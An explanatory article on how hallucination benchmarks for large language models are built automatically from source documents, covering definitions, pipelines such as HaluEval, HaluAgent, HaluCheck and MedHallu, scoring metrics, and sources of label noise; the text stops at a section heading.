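# Automatic construction of LLM hallucination benchmarks from source documents

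## What a hallucination benchmark item is and why its construction is automated

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the user's text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and each confidently gave a different wrong answer. Even the strongest models still hallucinate, and hallucination scores are still used to rank new releases. For example, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported benchmark results in which Google's model was the least likely to hallucinate.

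A hallucination benchmark is a collection of test items for measuring hallucination. Early benchmarks relied heavily on people to write or label the items. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly given both jobs to language models. A program gives a model a document and asks for a question with its correct answer, then for a plausible false answer. Another prompted model removes items that look faulty. This makes large benchmarks cheap to build, but they are useful only if the recorded labels are right (wrong labels are called label noise) and if someone who has never seen the source cannot pick out the false answers from features such as length or negation (a flaw called cue leakage).

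### Unfaithful and untrue

A language model is said to hallucinate when it departs from a source it was given or when it states something false about the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated these two failures in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence news summaries. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as hallucinated. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the article, as when one system called Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, a former mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside the article. Three annotators judged each of 2,500 summaries of BBC articles, most written by machines and some by BBC journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, mostly extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also factually wrong. The rest were true,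 even though the article did not support them. For example, one system correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, a year the article does not mention.

The definitions usually used today come from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds a remark about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article doesn't show whether the remark is true.

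Chatbots complicated this because people mostly use them without a source document, and researchers began to use "hallucination" for factual errors as well. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlapping schemes (intrinsic and extrinsic, faithfulness and factuality) as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Some researchers object to the wider usage. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or with the model's training data, and call only the second kind extrinsic. On their view, a model whose training ended in September 2023 has not hallucinated if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, because the answer is out of date but consistent with its training data. But a model has hallucinated if it reads a document that places the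 2024 games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked where the document says they took place, even though Paris is the true answer.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask benchmark builders to state three things: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Output is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that is false in the reference world under that rule. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but not if the real world is. Under this definition, claims can be true, false or unknown, and only false ones count against the model. An unsupported addition therefore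 passes if nothing contradicts it, whereas Maynez and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, so two careful benchmarks can label the same sentence differently.

The most important terms for benchmark items are "unfaithful" and "non-factual". An answer is unfaithful if it contradicts its source or goes beyond what the source supports, and non-factual if it is false about the world, though many answers are both.

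### One item in full

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write *HaluEval*, one of the first large benchmarks of this kind. Their instructions include a worked example, about a road in Kentucky, that has every part a typical item needs.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source passage (paraphrased) | A nine-mile byway begins south of Morehead, Kentucky, and drivers can reach it by U.S. Highway 60. Morehead is a city in Rowan County on US 60 (the historic Midland Trail) and Interstate 64. |
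| Question (paraphrased) | Which U.S. highway leads to Zilpo Road and also bears the name Midland Trail? |
| Correct answer | U.S. Highway 60 |
| False answer | U.S. Highway 70 |

The answer "U.S. Highway 70" contradicts the passage and is false about the world, so it is a hallucination in both senses. Other answers can be a hallucination in only one sense. If someone edited the passage to name Highway 70 throughout, "U.S. Highway 60" would be unfaithful to the passage but still true. An answer that gave Highway 60 and added the year the highway opened would be unsupported by the passage, whether or not the year was right.

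Even this simple item requires the reader to assume that Zilpo Road is the nine-mile byway, because the passage never uses the name. Most people will assume this without noticing, but a strict checker might fairly object that the passage does not settle the question.

### What the items test, and how results are scored

An item like this has two uses. The first is to test whether a model answers correctly. The model gets the question, with or without the passage, and a person or program compares its reply with the correct answer. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on Chinese questions in this way. Results are often summarized as a hallucination rate, which usually means the share of a model's answers that are scored as hallucinated, but some benchmarks define it differently. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, it is the share of checkable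 claims that are hallucinated, so one long answer can contribute many claims. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all answers that were not fully correct, including refusals. On that benchmark, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which is 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Comparing hallucination rates across benchmarks without checking the denominator can therefore be misleading.

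The second use is to test a detector, meaning a model or method that judges whether a given answer is hallucinated. The detector is given the Zilpo Road question with one of the two answers and must classify that answer as hallucinated or not. HaluEval was built for this purpose. ChatGPT, which had written the false answers, classified only 62.59% of the question-answering items correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The figure rose to 76.83% when Li and colleagues supplied facts from Wikipedia. Without the source passage, a detector can't check whether an answer is faithful to it, so the item tests its knowledge of Kentucky highways instead. Liu and colleagues criticise HaluEval on this ground, saying that some of its cases stay ambiguous because it doesn't firmly specify either the reference world or the model's view of it.

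Besides accuracy, detection studies report F1 and AUC. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that it catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common hallucinated answers are. A detector that flags every answer scores 0.67 when half the answers are hallucinated and 0.18 when a tenth are. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so it does not depend on the share of hallucinated answers. The same detector gets an AUC of 0.5, the value for guessing, in both cases.

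Agreement between the people who label or check items needs a different correction. If two labellers each mark 90% of answers as correct, they will agree on 82% of them by luck alone. Cohen's kappa (for two labellers), Fleiss's kappa (for more) and Krippendorff's alpha (for any number, with gaps allowed) all rescale agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The kappas have this form:

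(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. For comparison, Li and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811 among the people who labelled 5,000 ChatGPT responses, and the alphas in Zhang and colleagues' human checks range from 0.71 to 0.89. The choice of labels also affects agreement. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) began labelling *MUCH*, a benchmark in four European languages, with "correct", "incorrect" and "neutral", but dropped "neutral" after finding that it caused most of the disagreements.

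### From document to test

HaluAgent, the pipeline that Zhang and colleagues built to produce C-FAITH, follows the usual stages. A model first extracts a piece of knowledge from a document and writes a question with its correct answer. It then writes three false answers per question and labels each by type of error, such as a wrong entity or a wrong time or place. The model, or set of prompted model roles, that does this writing is called the generator. A verifier, which is also a prompted model but has written rules, then accepts or rejects the results. Finally, a template turns the accepted material into test formats. For example, the Zilpo Road material could become an open question, a multiple-choice question with Highway 70 among the options, and a true-or-false statement about either highway.

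The format stage inflates a benchmark's reported size because the same question can appear in several formats. C-FAITH has 60,702 entries from 1,399 documents, but only 16,713 of them are open questions. The rest restate those questions as 33,426 true-or-false entries, two per question, and 10,563 multiple-choice entries. The benchmark's coverage depends on the number of distinct questions, which is a little over a quarter of the total.

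Pipelines have taken on more of the work over time. Li and colleagues started in 2023 from existing datasets, including HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one place. For those items ChatGPT had to supply only the false answer and then choose the harder of two candidates. HaluAgent, two years later, began with raw web documents and wrote the questions as well. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, had models plant errors in Wikipedia passages, in material from existing question sets and in records of AI agents using software tools, and used several models to cross-check the outcome. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, holds 42,980 pairs of clean and altered texts in Chinese and English. (One part of it is also named HaluAgent and has nothing to do with the earlier pipeline.)

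In all of these benchmarks, the generated false answers are prompted hallucinations, meaning that a model was told to write them. The alternative is to collect the mistakes models make when they try to answer correctly, which are natural hallucinations. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built the PsiloQA dataset this way in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, asking 24 models questions about Wikipedia passages without showing them the passages. Finding the errors in such answers, whether people or software do it, is the expensive step.

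### Why builders automate

The reason builders give most often for automating construction is cost. Dentan and colleagues timed human labellers at roughly 350 claims an hour, so labelling all of MUCH by hand would have taken about 100 hours. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled every claim, for about $50 in total. The 100 hours of human work would have cost $2,500 at $25 an hour, the wage that Rykov and colleagues cite for the annotators of RAGTruth, a human-labelled benchmark. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of labelling PsiloQA at $535, against a rough estimate of $3,000 for the question-answering part of RAGTruth. PsiloQA has about 70,000 labelled answers and that part of RAGTruth has about 6,000, so the human labels cost more than sixty times as much per answer.

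The automatic labels come with a selection effect that is easy to miss. Dentan and colleagues kept only the answers on which their two labelling models agreed about every claim, and discarded about a quarter of what they had generated. The discarded answers probably include many of the hard cases.

Natural hallucinations are also hard to gather. Qiu and colleagues describe them as infrequent, unpredictable and different from one model to the next. For the human-labelled part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues selected 5,000 user queries on which ChatGPT's repeated answers diverged most, because hallucinations were likely there, and had three people label each response. Even so, only 977 responses (19.5%) contained a hallucination, so finding each one took about fifteen human judgements. A builder who has a model plant an error knows where it is and what it replaced, so in principle nobody needs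 to label it, provided the model really did write something false when told to.

Automation also makes it easier to build tests for subjects and languages that have few. Zhang and colleagues built C-FAITH partly because most hallucination benchmarks were in English. PsiloQA covers 14 languages, and Dentan and colleagues considered it too expensive to add languages to MUCH by hand. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) combines automatic error injection with human validation across several languages. *K-FinHallu* (2026) covers multi-turn conversations about Korean finance. Jackson and colleagues used a question-writing agent to produce 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, and needed people only for review.

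The remaining motive is to avoid contamination, the presence of test items in the training data of the model under test. A published benchmark tends to end up on the web and then in training sets. Bang and colleagues found that this had already happened to TruthfulQA, a widely used set of trick questions, and that some of its recorded answers were wrong. They therefore generate new questions for every evaluation. This makes it harder to reproduce a result exactly, so they also require scores to vary little from one generated version to the next. *YourBench* (2025), a general tool for turning documents into tests, comes with documents published only after March 2025, which cannot be in the training data of models trained earlier. Testing a model on material absent from its training data requires new documents like these. New questions about old Wikipedia pages stop a model from memorising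 the test, but the facts may still be in its training data. Bang and colleagues want them to be, because they are testing recall of that data.

Some builders still choose not to automate. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), which tests for hallucinations about electrical power systems, has 200 questions that its authors wrote by hand to keep out a model's assumptions and reasoning patterns. Two authors prepared the reference answers independently and then cross-checked them, with purpose-written solvers for the numerical problems.

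## Turning a document into a question and a correct answer

A pipeline that starts from raw documents needs a question and a correct answer before it can write a false answer. It selects documents, splits long ones into passages, extracts a fact, writes a question and answer about that fact, and removes duplicates. Mistakes at this stage affect the rest of the item. For example, if the recorded answer is wrong, one of the answers labeled false may be correct.

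### How HaluAgent writes its questions

Zhang and colleagues took their 1,399 documents from Chinese reference sites, including the online encyclopedias Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike, and Sogou Baike. The documents cover six topics: celebrities, entertainment, education, astronomy and geography, biology, and culture. HaluAgent wrote about 12 questions per document. Zhang and colleagues don't mention splitting the documents, perhaps because most encyclopedia entries fit whole in a prompt.

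Qwen-2-72B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generates all the text. Every prompt contains, in order, a statement of the task, a list of rules, example inputs with human-written outputs, and the new input. Once the model has extracted a piece of knowledge from a document, later steps use the extract instead of the document. HaluAgent's own check of the correct answer and the later human audit of a sample both used only the extract, so neither would catch an error the model made while extracting it.

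Under the original rules, the question had to be as difficult as possible and related to the extracted knowledge, and the answer had to be correct, factual and logical. Zhang and colleagues then had a model revise the rules over several rounds, using the faults that the verifier found in output from 60 trial documents. Under the revised rules, questions must still be hard, but the answer must now be in the extract and rest on specific information there, without assumptions or common-sense inferences. HaluEval's Zilpo Road question would break the rule against assumptions, because the reader has to assume that the road is the byway in the passage.

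The revision made little difference to the answers meant to be correct, since 97.5% of them passed HaluAgent's check beforehand and 98.55% passed after two rounds. Three Chinese college students reached a similar result when they labelled 300 of these answers from unfiltered output. By majority vote, they judged 96.33% to be right, given the extract. These results are good, but they do not measure whether a question makes sense on its own or has only one right answer.

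HaluAgent's deduplication applies to answer options. Zhang and colleagues kept a multiple-choice entry only if its false options were distinct, so C-FAITH has fewer multiple-choice entries than open questions. They don't describe removing repeated questions, although a dozen questions about one encyclopedia entry could easily overlap. Other builders compare questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of unsolved biomedical research questions, converts each question into a vector representing its meaning and treats two questions as duplicates if their vectors' cosine similarity is at least 0.90 (identical vectors score 1).

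### Other routes from document to question

HaluAgent's authors chose the documents themselves. Liang, Arun and colleagues (2024), in *THaMES*, built a tool that accepts whatever PDF, text or CSV files a user supplies. For their own test set they used political news, academic papers and Wikipedia articles. The tool splits the files into passages and draws them at random, with weights that favour the passages it has used least:

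p_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j, where w_i = 1 / (c_i + 1)

Here p_i is the probability of drawing passage i, and c_i is the number of times the tool has already drawn it. A passage that has never been drawn has a weight of 1 and one drawn three times has a weight of 1/4, so the undrawn passage is four times as likely to be drawn next. Liang and colleagues found that this weighting covered the collection more evenly than plain random sampling.

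GPT-4o-mini then writes simple questions in batches, which costs less than writing them one at a time and reduces repetition. Further prompts turn many of these into five harder types:

- reasoning questions, which require an inference
- multi-context questions, which draw on several passages
- situational questions, which add a user's circumstances
- distracting questions, which include irrelevant material
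- double questions, which ask two things at once

An LLM writes the correct answers from the passages, using a separate prompt. The finished set has 2,100 items. Liang and colleagues report 300 per type, which would make only 1,800 for six types. Their answer-writing prompt lists a seventh type, "conditionals", which may explain the difference.

A benchmark can also do without reference answers, as *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) does. It gave GPT-4 the text of 2,519 biomedical research papers and asked for examination questions, of which 8,573 remained after filtering. To score a model's reply, one model splits it into single facts and another checks each fact using online sources. This avoids errors from wrong reference answers, but it makes the scores depend on the model that checks the facts.

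The most fully documented pipeline of this kind produced PubHealthBench, a multiple-choice test of what models know about UK government health guidance. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK Health Security Agency, reports how much material was left after each step.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect current guidance | 1,150 documents |
| Split documents at their headings | 20,488 passages |
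| Keep passages of up to about 2,000 words that contain a health recommendation | 7,946 passages |
| Write two questions per passage and drop badly formatted output | 15,666 questions |
| Remove questions that a model flagged as faulty | 14,440 questions |
| Remove withdrawn guidance and balance web pages against PDFs | 8,090 questions from 687 documents |

The generator receives each passage with the headings above it and the passages on either side. Before writing a question, it must list the important points in the passage and then any context the question must include, such as the disease or patient group. It then writes one correct answer and six wrong ones. Harris and colleagues kept in reserve about 4,000 of the questions dropped at the last step, and may use them as a private test.

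Harris and colleagues also tested the model that flagged faulty questions. Two experts labelled 150 questions from an early version of the pipeline and agreed on 81% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.39. After a third expert helped settle the disagreements, about 16% of the questions counted as faulty. The model flagged 44% of the sample, and removing those questions would have cut the faulty share to about 8%. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the flagged questions were sound and that the model missed more than a quarter of the faulty ones. Harris and colleagues accept the loss of sound questions because replacements cost little. With a better generator and prompt, the same kind of check flagged only 8% of questions in the final run.

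Experts then reviewed 800 questions from the finished benchmark and judged 5.5% to be ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). At that rate, the full set would contain about 445 such questions.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from a knowledge graph, which avoids the problem of extracting them from prose. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form of entity, relation and value, such as "Robin Williams, occupation, actor". The program samples entities from Wikidata, which has about 118 million, and favours less common types so that common ones, such as humans, do not dominate. It discards relations that are trivial (a given name), not text (an image) or irrelevant (an official website), and picks three of the rest at random. It skips entities with fewer than three usable relations. The program then words the question using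 a template. The question about Robin Williams asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes his occupation, place of birth and children.

Because the template is fixed and the values come from the database, no model can misread a passage or write an unclear question. An audit in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a set of Korean speech benchmarks, supports this approach, though it covered only 118 questions across four construction methods. Annotators found that all the questions a program generated by rule from data about the speakers were answerable, compared with 90.0% of those written by a language model and 89.7% of those written by hand. But knowledge graphs limit what a benchmark can ask. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata's coverage is uneven, with non-English entities and marginalised topics underrepresented.

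### Where questions and answers go wrong

A common fault is that a question makes sense only alongside its source passage. Liang and colleagues cite a question about how many Russian politicians were on a US Treasury list "released on Monday". Only someone who has read the news article knows which Monday. Seo and colleagues rejected a question about which "MEM" was the most computationally efficient, because it relies on a comparison in one particular paper. Such questions do little harm if the tested model also gets the passage, but all five benchmarks test models without it, and the questions are useless for that.

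Builders mostly rely on wording to find questions that can't be answered without the source document. Seo and colleagues discarded questions with phrases such as "the study", "mentioned" or "was used", and manually checked those that might still be answerable. Liang and colleagues use a word filter only to select questions for GPT-4o-mini to judge. Their filter matches any question that contains the letters "the", so it probably sends most questions to the model. Word lists can also miss questions that depend on the source. For example, "How many patients received the higher dose?" contains no suspicious phrase but is unanswerable without the study. The model-run check in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers this case because it rejects questions that depend on a particular paper's methods or results, as well as banning phrases such as "this paper".

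Rewriting can make many of these questions understandable without the source. Researchers call this decontextualization, and *AraDynFact* (2026), an Arabic benchmark that turns facts extracted from a text into questions, draws on earlier work that trained models to do it. The clearest measurement comes from *OpenBioRQ*, where a rewriting step raised the share of questions that stood on their own from 51.6% to 85.4%, as judged by a model on a sample of 500. HaluAgent's rules, before and after revision, do not require questions to stand on their own.

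Other questions have several right answers. Suppose one passage of health guidance tells people with food poisoning to drink plenty of fluids, and another tells them to stay off work until 48 hours after their symptoms stop. A question about what these people should do might have the first as its recorded answer and the second as a wrong option. In most of the invalid questions that Harris and colleagues found in their review, a wrong option was arguably as good as the recorded answer. They had instructed the generator to avoid this, but they had also asked for wrong options that would challenge a public health expert, and more plausible options are more likely to be correct.

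A passage can show that an answer is correct, but it usually can't show that the answer is the only correct one. *CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for AI search agents, requires either evidence that each plausible alternative found during its audit qualifies or a fact that rules it out. A failed search doesn't settle the matter either way. Few pipelines include such a check. Liang and colleagues require a single, fixed answer, yet their prompt for multi-context questions asks the generator to add "non-deterministic layers", which seems to invite questions without one. Questions built from knowledge graphs can also have several correct answers, for example when a person has more than one occupation.

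Sometimes a question contains its own answer, as in "Which highway, also known as US 60, leads to Zilpo Road?" Liang and colleagues explicitly forbid such questions. The risk increases when a pipeline adds detail to make a question clearer. Robertson and colleagues add a person's years of birth and death to distinguish people with the same name, which would give away the answer if the question also asked for a date of birth. They intend the added context to reveal nothing that the question tests. None of the five projects reports how often its questions give away the answer.

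Pipelines also tend to select facts that are easy to extract and check, such as names and dates. Zhang and colleagues observe that questions about entities, times and places have a single definite answer. Judging from the hallucination rates they publish for each type, they scored about 2,100 open questions. Roughly 730 concerned entities and 390 concerned times or places, together just over half. Only about 30 compared two entities (the rates for that type are nearly all multiples of 1/33), and their example of a comparison asks which of two musicians was born first, which also depends on dates. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still be unreliable when it explains causes or summarises a dispute. Harris and colleagues, by contrast, tell their generator to ignore phone numbers and other minor details.

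Some faults arise before a question is written. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions that require evidence from several scientific papers, retired 35 items after a human audit. About half failed because software had misread a paper's web page or extracted the wrong section, and an automated check had missed the error. Six were trivial or of low quality, and in another six the recorded answer was on topic but did not answer the question, for instance by explaining what happened instead of how it happened.

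The wording of questions seems to be a weaker point than the accuracy of answers. In *SPM-Bench* (2026), an automatically written test on scanning probe microscopy, four leading models rated 200 questions on a five-point scale. All four rated the clarity of the questions lower than the correctness of the answers, with averages of 3.96 and 4.42. But these were models judging a model's work, and human experts might have rated both lower.

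### Treating the document as true

One rule in HaluAgent's check on correct answers lets the checking model treat the extracted knowledge as fact. Another requires the answer to be true and reasonable in itself, but the model can judge this only from its training. In effect, the pipeline relies on the document being correct when written and still correct at test time, and on the extract preserving its meaning.

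Assuming that the source document is correct is safe in a test of faithfulness, where the tested model gets the passage and has to stick to it. C-FAITH instead tests whether models know facts about the world. If Baidu Baike has the wrong birth year for a painter, C-FAITH will count a model that gives the right year as hallucinating. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the benchmark uses the encyclopedia as its reference world, even though its results are about the real world.

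An answer that was correct when the source was written may also have become wrong since. An encyclopedia entry from 2022 would name China as the world's most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. Liang and colleagues tell their generator to make sure that the answer has not changed since the passage was written, but the passage alone can't establish this. Harris and colleagues handle the problem better. They removed questions based on withdrawn guidance and worded their multiple-choice prompt to ask about the guidance as it stood on 8 January 2025. The date matters because 31% of their questions come from documents that the government had revised at least partly during 2024.

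Harris and colleagues ask what UK guidance recommends, so the guidance determines the correct answer even if its advice is medically mistaken. They only have to show that they used the current version. An encyclopedia, however, can misreport a painter's birth year, so confirming the answer requires a second source, which HaluAgent doesn't use.

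## Writing false answers on instruction and keeping the hardest

Once a pipeline has a question and its correct answer, it needs at least one false answer. Usually a model writes one on request, and the builders label it as hallucinated because they asked for a hallucination. They also ask for answers that sound right, because an obviously false answer makes a poor test. Many builders then keep the false answers that other models fail to spot. But if the generator accidentally writes something true, good detectors will accept it, and the item will look like one of the hardest in the benchmark.

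### How HaluEval writes and selects false answers

The automatically written part of HaluEval has 30,000 false texts, split evenly between answers to questions, replies in conversations and summaries of news articles. For the questions, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage, a question and the correct answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt describes four ways to do this, with worked examples:

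- contradict the passage, inventing information if necessary
- misunderstand the question
- answer at the wrong level of detail, either too general or too specific
- give an answer that does not follow from the passage

The false answer can be at most about five words longer than the correct one. Length could still reveal which answer is false, because a three-word answer such as "U.S. Highway 60" could have a false counterpart of eight words.

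ChatGPT wrote two candidate answers for each question. In the one-pass method, it received the whole prompt at once. In the conversational method, Li and colleagues gave it the instructions one part at a time, made sure it could follow each part, and then asked for the answer. They expected the two methods to produce different kinds of errors.

About half of the false answers (5,102 of 10,000) have the wrong level of detail. These are the most doubtful, because a vague answer can be true. "A federal highway" is an unhelpful reply to the Zilpo Road question, but it is factual and faithful to the passage. One pattern in the prompt for summaries even calls for a summary that is factual but goes beyond the article. ChatGPT used this pattern for 2,614 of the 10,000 false summaries. The worked example concerns a sick chameleon that a dog walker found in a park. The false summary says that its owners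 had abandoned it in Cardiff, but the article mentions release by the owners only as a possibility and never mentions Cardiff. The summary marked as correct also places the chameleon in Cardiff, so by a strict standard both are unfaithful.

In the selection step, ChatGPT must pick one of the two candidates as "the best and correct answer", even if both are wrong. The worked examples pair a correct answer with a false one, which trains ChatGPT to pick the correct one. In the real task both candidates should be false, and Li and colleagues expected ChatGPT to pick the one closest to the correct answer.

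This step selects for plausibility and never checks that the chosen answer is false. In fact, if one candidate happens to be correct, the instructions tell ChatGPT to choose it. Suppose that each candidate has a probability p of being accidentally correct, that the two are independent, and that the selector always recognises a correct answer. The share of "false" answers that are really correct is then

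1 − (1 − p)²

If p is 5%, the share after selection is 9.75%, almost twice what it would be if the pipeline kept a candidate at random. ChatGPT was a less reliable judge than this calculation assumes, so the real effect was probably smaller. Li and colleagues say that the generated samples still need quality control.

A later pipeline from Amazon gives some weight to falsity. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had a model write three candidates for each error pattern and then score each from 1 to 10. They used scores because models asked to choose directly between answers tend to favour certain positions in the list. (HaluEval's template always puts the one-pass candidate first.) Scores are higher for candidates that are more hallucinated and more plausible. This is an improvement, but both qualities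 share a single score, so a very plausible answer can win even if it is barely false. Xie and colleagues also had to word the generator's role carefully, since safety measures can stop a model from writing falsehoods.

### HaluAgent's six error types

HaluAgent writes its three false answers from the question and the correct answer, without choosing a type of error in advance. A separate step then compares each false answer with the correct one and assigns it one of six error types. The examples below come from Zhang and colleagues.

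| Error type | What is wrong | Example of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | It invents a concept or fact | Unicorns roamed the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC |
| Attribute error | It gives a real thing the wrong properties | Pens are mainly for painting and do not use ink |
| Entity error | It names the wrong person, work or event | The wrong film as winner of the top prize at Cannes |
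| Relation error | It compares two entities wrongly | The wrong one of two musicians as the elder |
| Spatiotemporal error | It gives the wrong time or place | June 14, 1605 as Rembrandt's date of birth |
| Reference error | It cites a source that does not exist | An invented research paper by "LeCun et al." |

Builders who assign types after the answers are written do not control the mix, which depends on the questions and on what the generator writes. The types also overlap. For example, an answer that invents a function for a pen is both a fabrication and an attribute error. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by counting any error about a property the question asks for as an attribute error.

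The type labels were the least reliable part of HaluAgent's output. With the original prompts, 71% of them passed HaluAgent's own check, compared with 88% of the false answers. After two rounds of prompt revision, these rates rose to 88.41% and 98.55%. A wrong type label matters less than a wrong true-or-false label because it affects only the breakdown of results by type.

### Editing true text in HaluCheck

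Qiu and colleagues start from a true text, have a model change details in it, and record each original and its replacement. They based the changes on mistakes models make in free writing. In descriptions of people and other encyclopedia subjects, models were especially unreliable on numbers and dates, and often wrong about people and man-made objects. HaluCheck's edits therefore attach a fact to the wrong entity, alter a number or add an invented detail.

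For a Wikipedia passage, software first finds the names, dates and numbers. The pipeline then sets the share to change at 10%, 25% or 60%, and the prompt asks for one of three degrees of subtlety:

- Obvious: an Israeli musical duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian one formed in 1985.
- Moderate: an actress who appeared in season 16 of a television show appears in season 13 instead.
- Subtle: a song's total run of 29 weeks becomes 28, and the model adds an unsupported citation of a trade magazine.

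A smaller part of HaluCheck consists of 1,000 entries with no true original. Models wrote these Wikipedia-style descriptions of people, places and institutions that do not exist.

If one model wrote all the false texts, a detector might learn to recognize that model's writing patterns instead of errors. Qiu and colleagues therefore split the editing among three models from different developers (Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick). All three models scored every edited text before it entered the benchmark.

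The three degrees describe what the prompt asked for, not how hard the errors are to find. On average, the tested models caught 87.5% of the obvious cases, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones, counting an answer of "uncertain" as half a catch. The number of errors may explain this. The passage about the song contains five altered details and the unsupported citation, and a detector needs to notice only one of them to classify the passage as hallucinated.

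Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the edits made the text less fluent, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives each successive word or word fragment. In Chinese, edited and original texts had almost the same perplexity (16.74 and 16.67). The gap was larger in English (12.14 and 11.05). They conclude that the edits are not visibly unnatural, which seems fair for Chinese. The English result is harder to interpret because a model that has learned the facts will give a false date a lower probability even in a fluent sentence. The gap may therefore reflect falsity, clumsy writing or both.

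Recording the edits makes a label easy to trace, but an edit can still leave a text acceptable. Qiu and colleagues inspected 100 items from each subset and judged about 98% of the edits to ordinary text to be valid. For records of AI agents at work, where the model changes one step and then adjusts the later ones to fit, they judged 92.19% valid in English and 84.10% in Chinese. In one of their published examples, an agent looking for a science fiction film reasons that, because the actor is Australian, it should check his Australian films first. HaluCheck labels this as a subtle hallucination, but it is arguably a sensible way to search.

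### MedHallu's loop

In HaluCheck, a prompt sets the difficulty. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, instead measured it by testing each false answer on other models. They took 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a dataset built from the abstracts of biomedical papers. Experts had annotated 1,000 of these, and the other 9,000 came from its machine-labelled part. Each question then goes through a loop:

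1. A generator, Qwen2.5-14B, receives the question, the correct answer and the relevant text from the abstract, and writes a false answer.
2. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B) see the two answers without the abstract, and each picks the one that looks more accurate.
3. Another model tests whether the false answer means the same as the correct one.
4. If the false answer fails either test, GPT-4o mini explains what gave it away, and the generator tries again with this feedback.
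5. If about five attempts fail, the pipeline keeps the attempt most similar to the correct answer.

The generator may choose between four types of error: misinterpreting the question, leaving out essential information, describing the wrong biological mechanism, and fabricating evidence. Pandit and colleagues found that letting it choose worked better than assigning a type, but misinterpretation accounts for 76% of the resulting benchmark and fabricated evidence for only 0.5%. These figures may be unreliable. In one published example, the source concludes that certain blood markers do not distinguish two forms of liver disease, while the false answer says that they help to tell types of the disease apart. This looks like a contradiction of the source, but it is labelled "misinterpretation of question".

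The votes in the second step determine a false answer's difficulty. It is hard if it misleads all three models, medium if two and easy if one. Pandit and colleagues give two inconsistent versions of the rule for keeping an answer. One requires it to mislead a majority of the models, and the other requires it to mislead at least one. The second version fits the difficulty levels better, because a majority rule would reject every easy answer.

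The test of meaning uses entailment, the relation in which one statement follows from another. A small model trained for this task scores how strongly the false answer H entails the correct answer G, and how strongly G entails H. The pipeline takes the lower score:

E(H, G) = min(NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H))

NLI stands for natural language inference. The pipeline keeps the false answer only if E is below 0.75. This removes paraphrases of the correct answer, because a statement and its paraphrase entail each other, so both scores are high.

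However, the test also lets through true answers that are incomplete. To illustrate missing information, Pandit and colleagues ask how penicillin treats strep throat and give "Penicillin kills bacteria" as the false answer, although it is true. If the correct answer explains how penicillin destroys the bacterial cell wall, it entails the short answer, perhaps with a score of 0.98. The short answer does not entail the correct one, so the score in that direction might be 0.10. E is then 0.10, and the short answer passes as a hallucination. A further check by a Llama model has the same weakness, because it tests only whether the two answers differ in meaning.

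The fallback in the last step carries a similar risk because it chooses the failed attempt most similar to the correct answer. Some attempts fail because they mislead none of the three models, and others because they mean the same as the correct answer. The fallback favours these paraphrases, which the entailment test was supposed to remove, and the pipeline would then record a correct answer as an "easy" hallucination.

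### Plausible but still false
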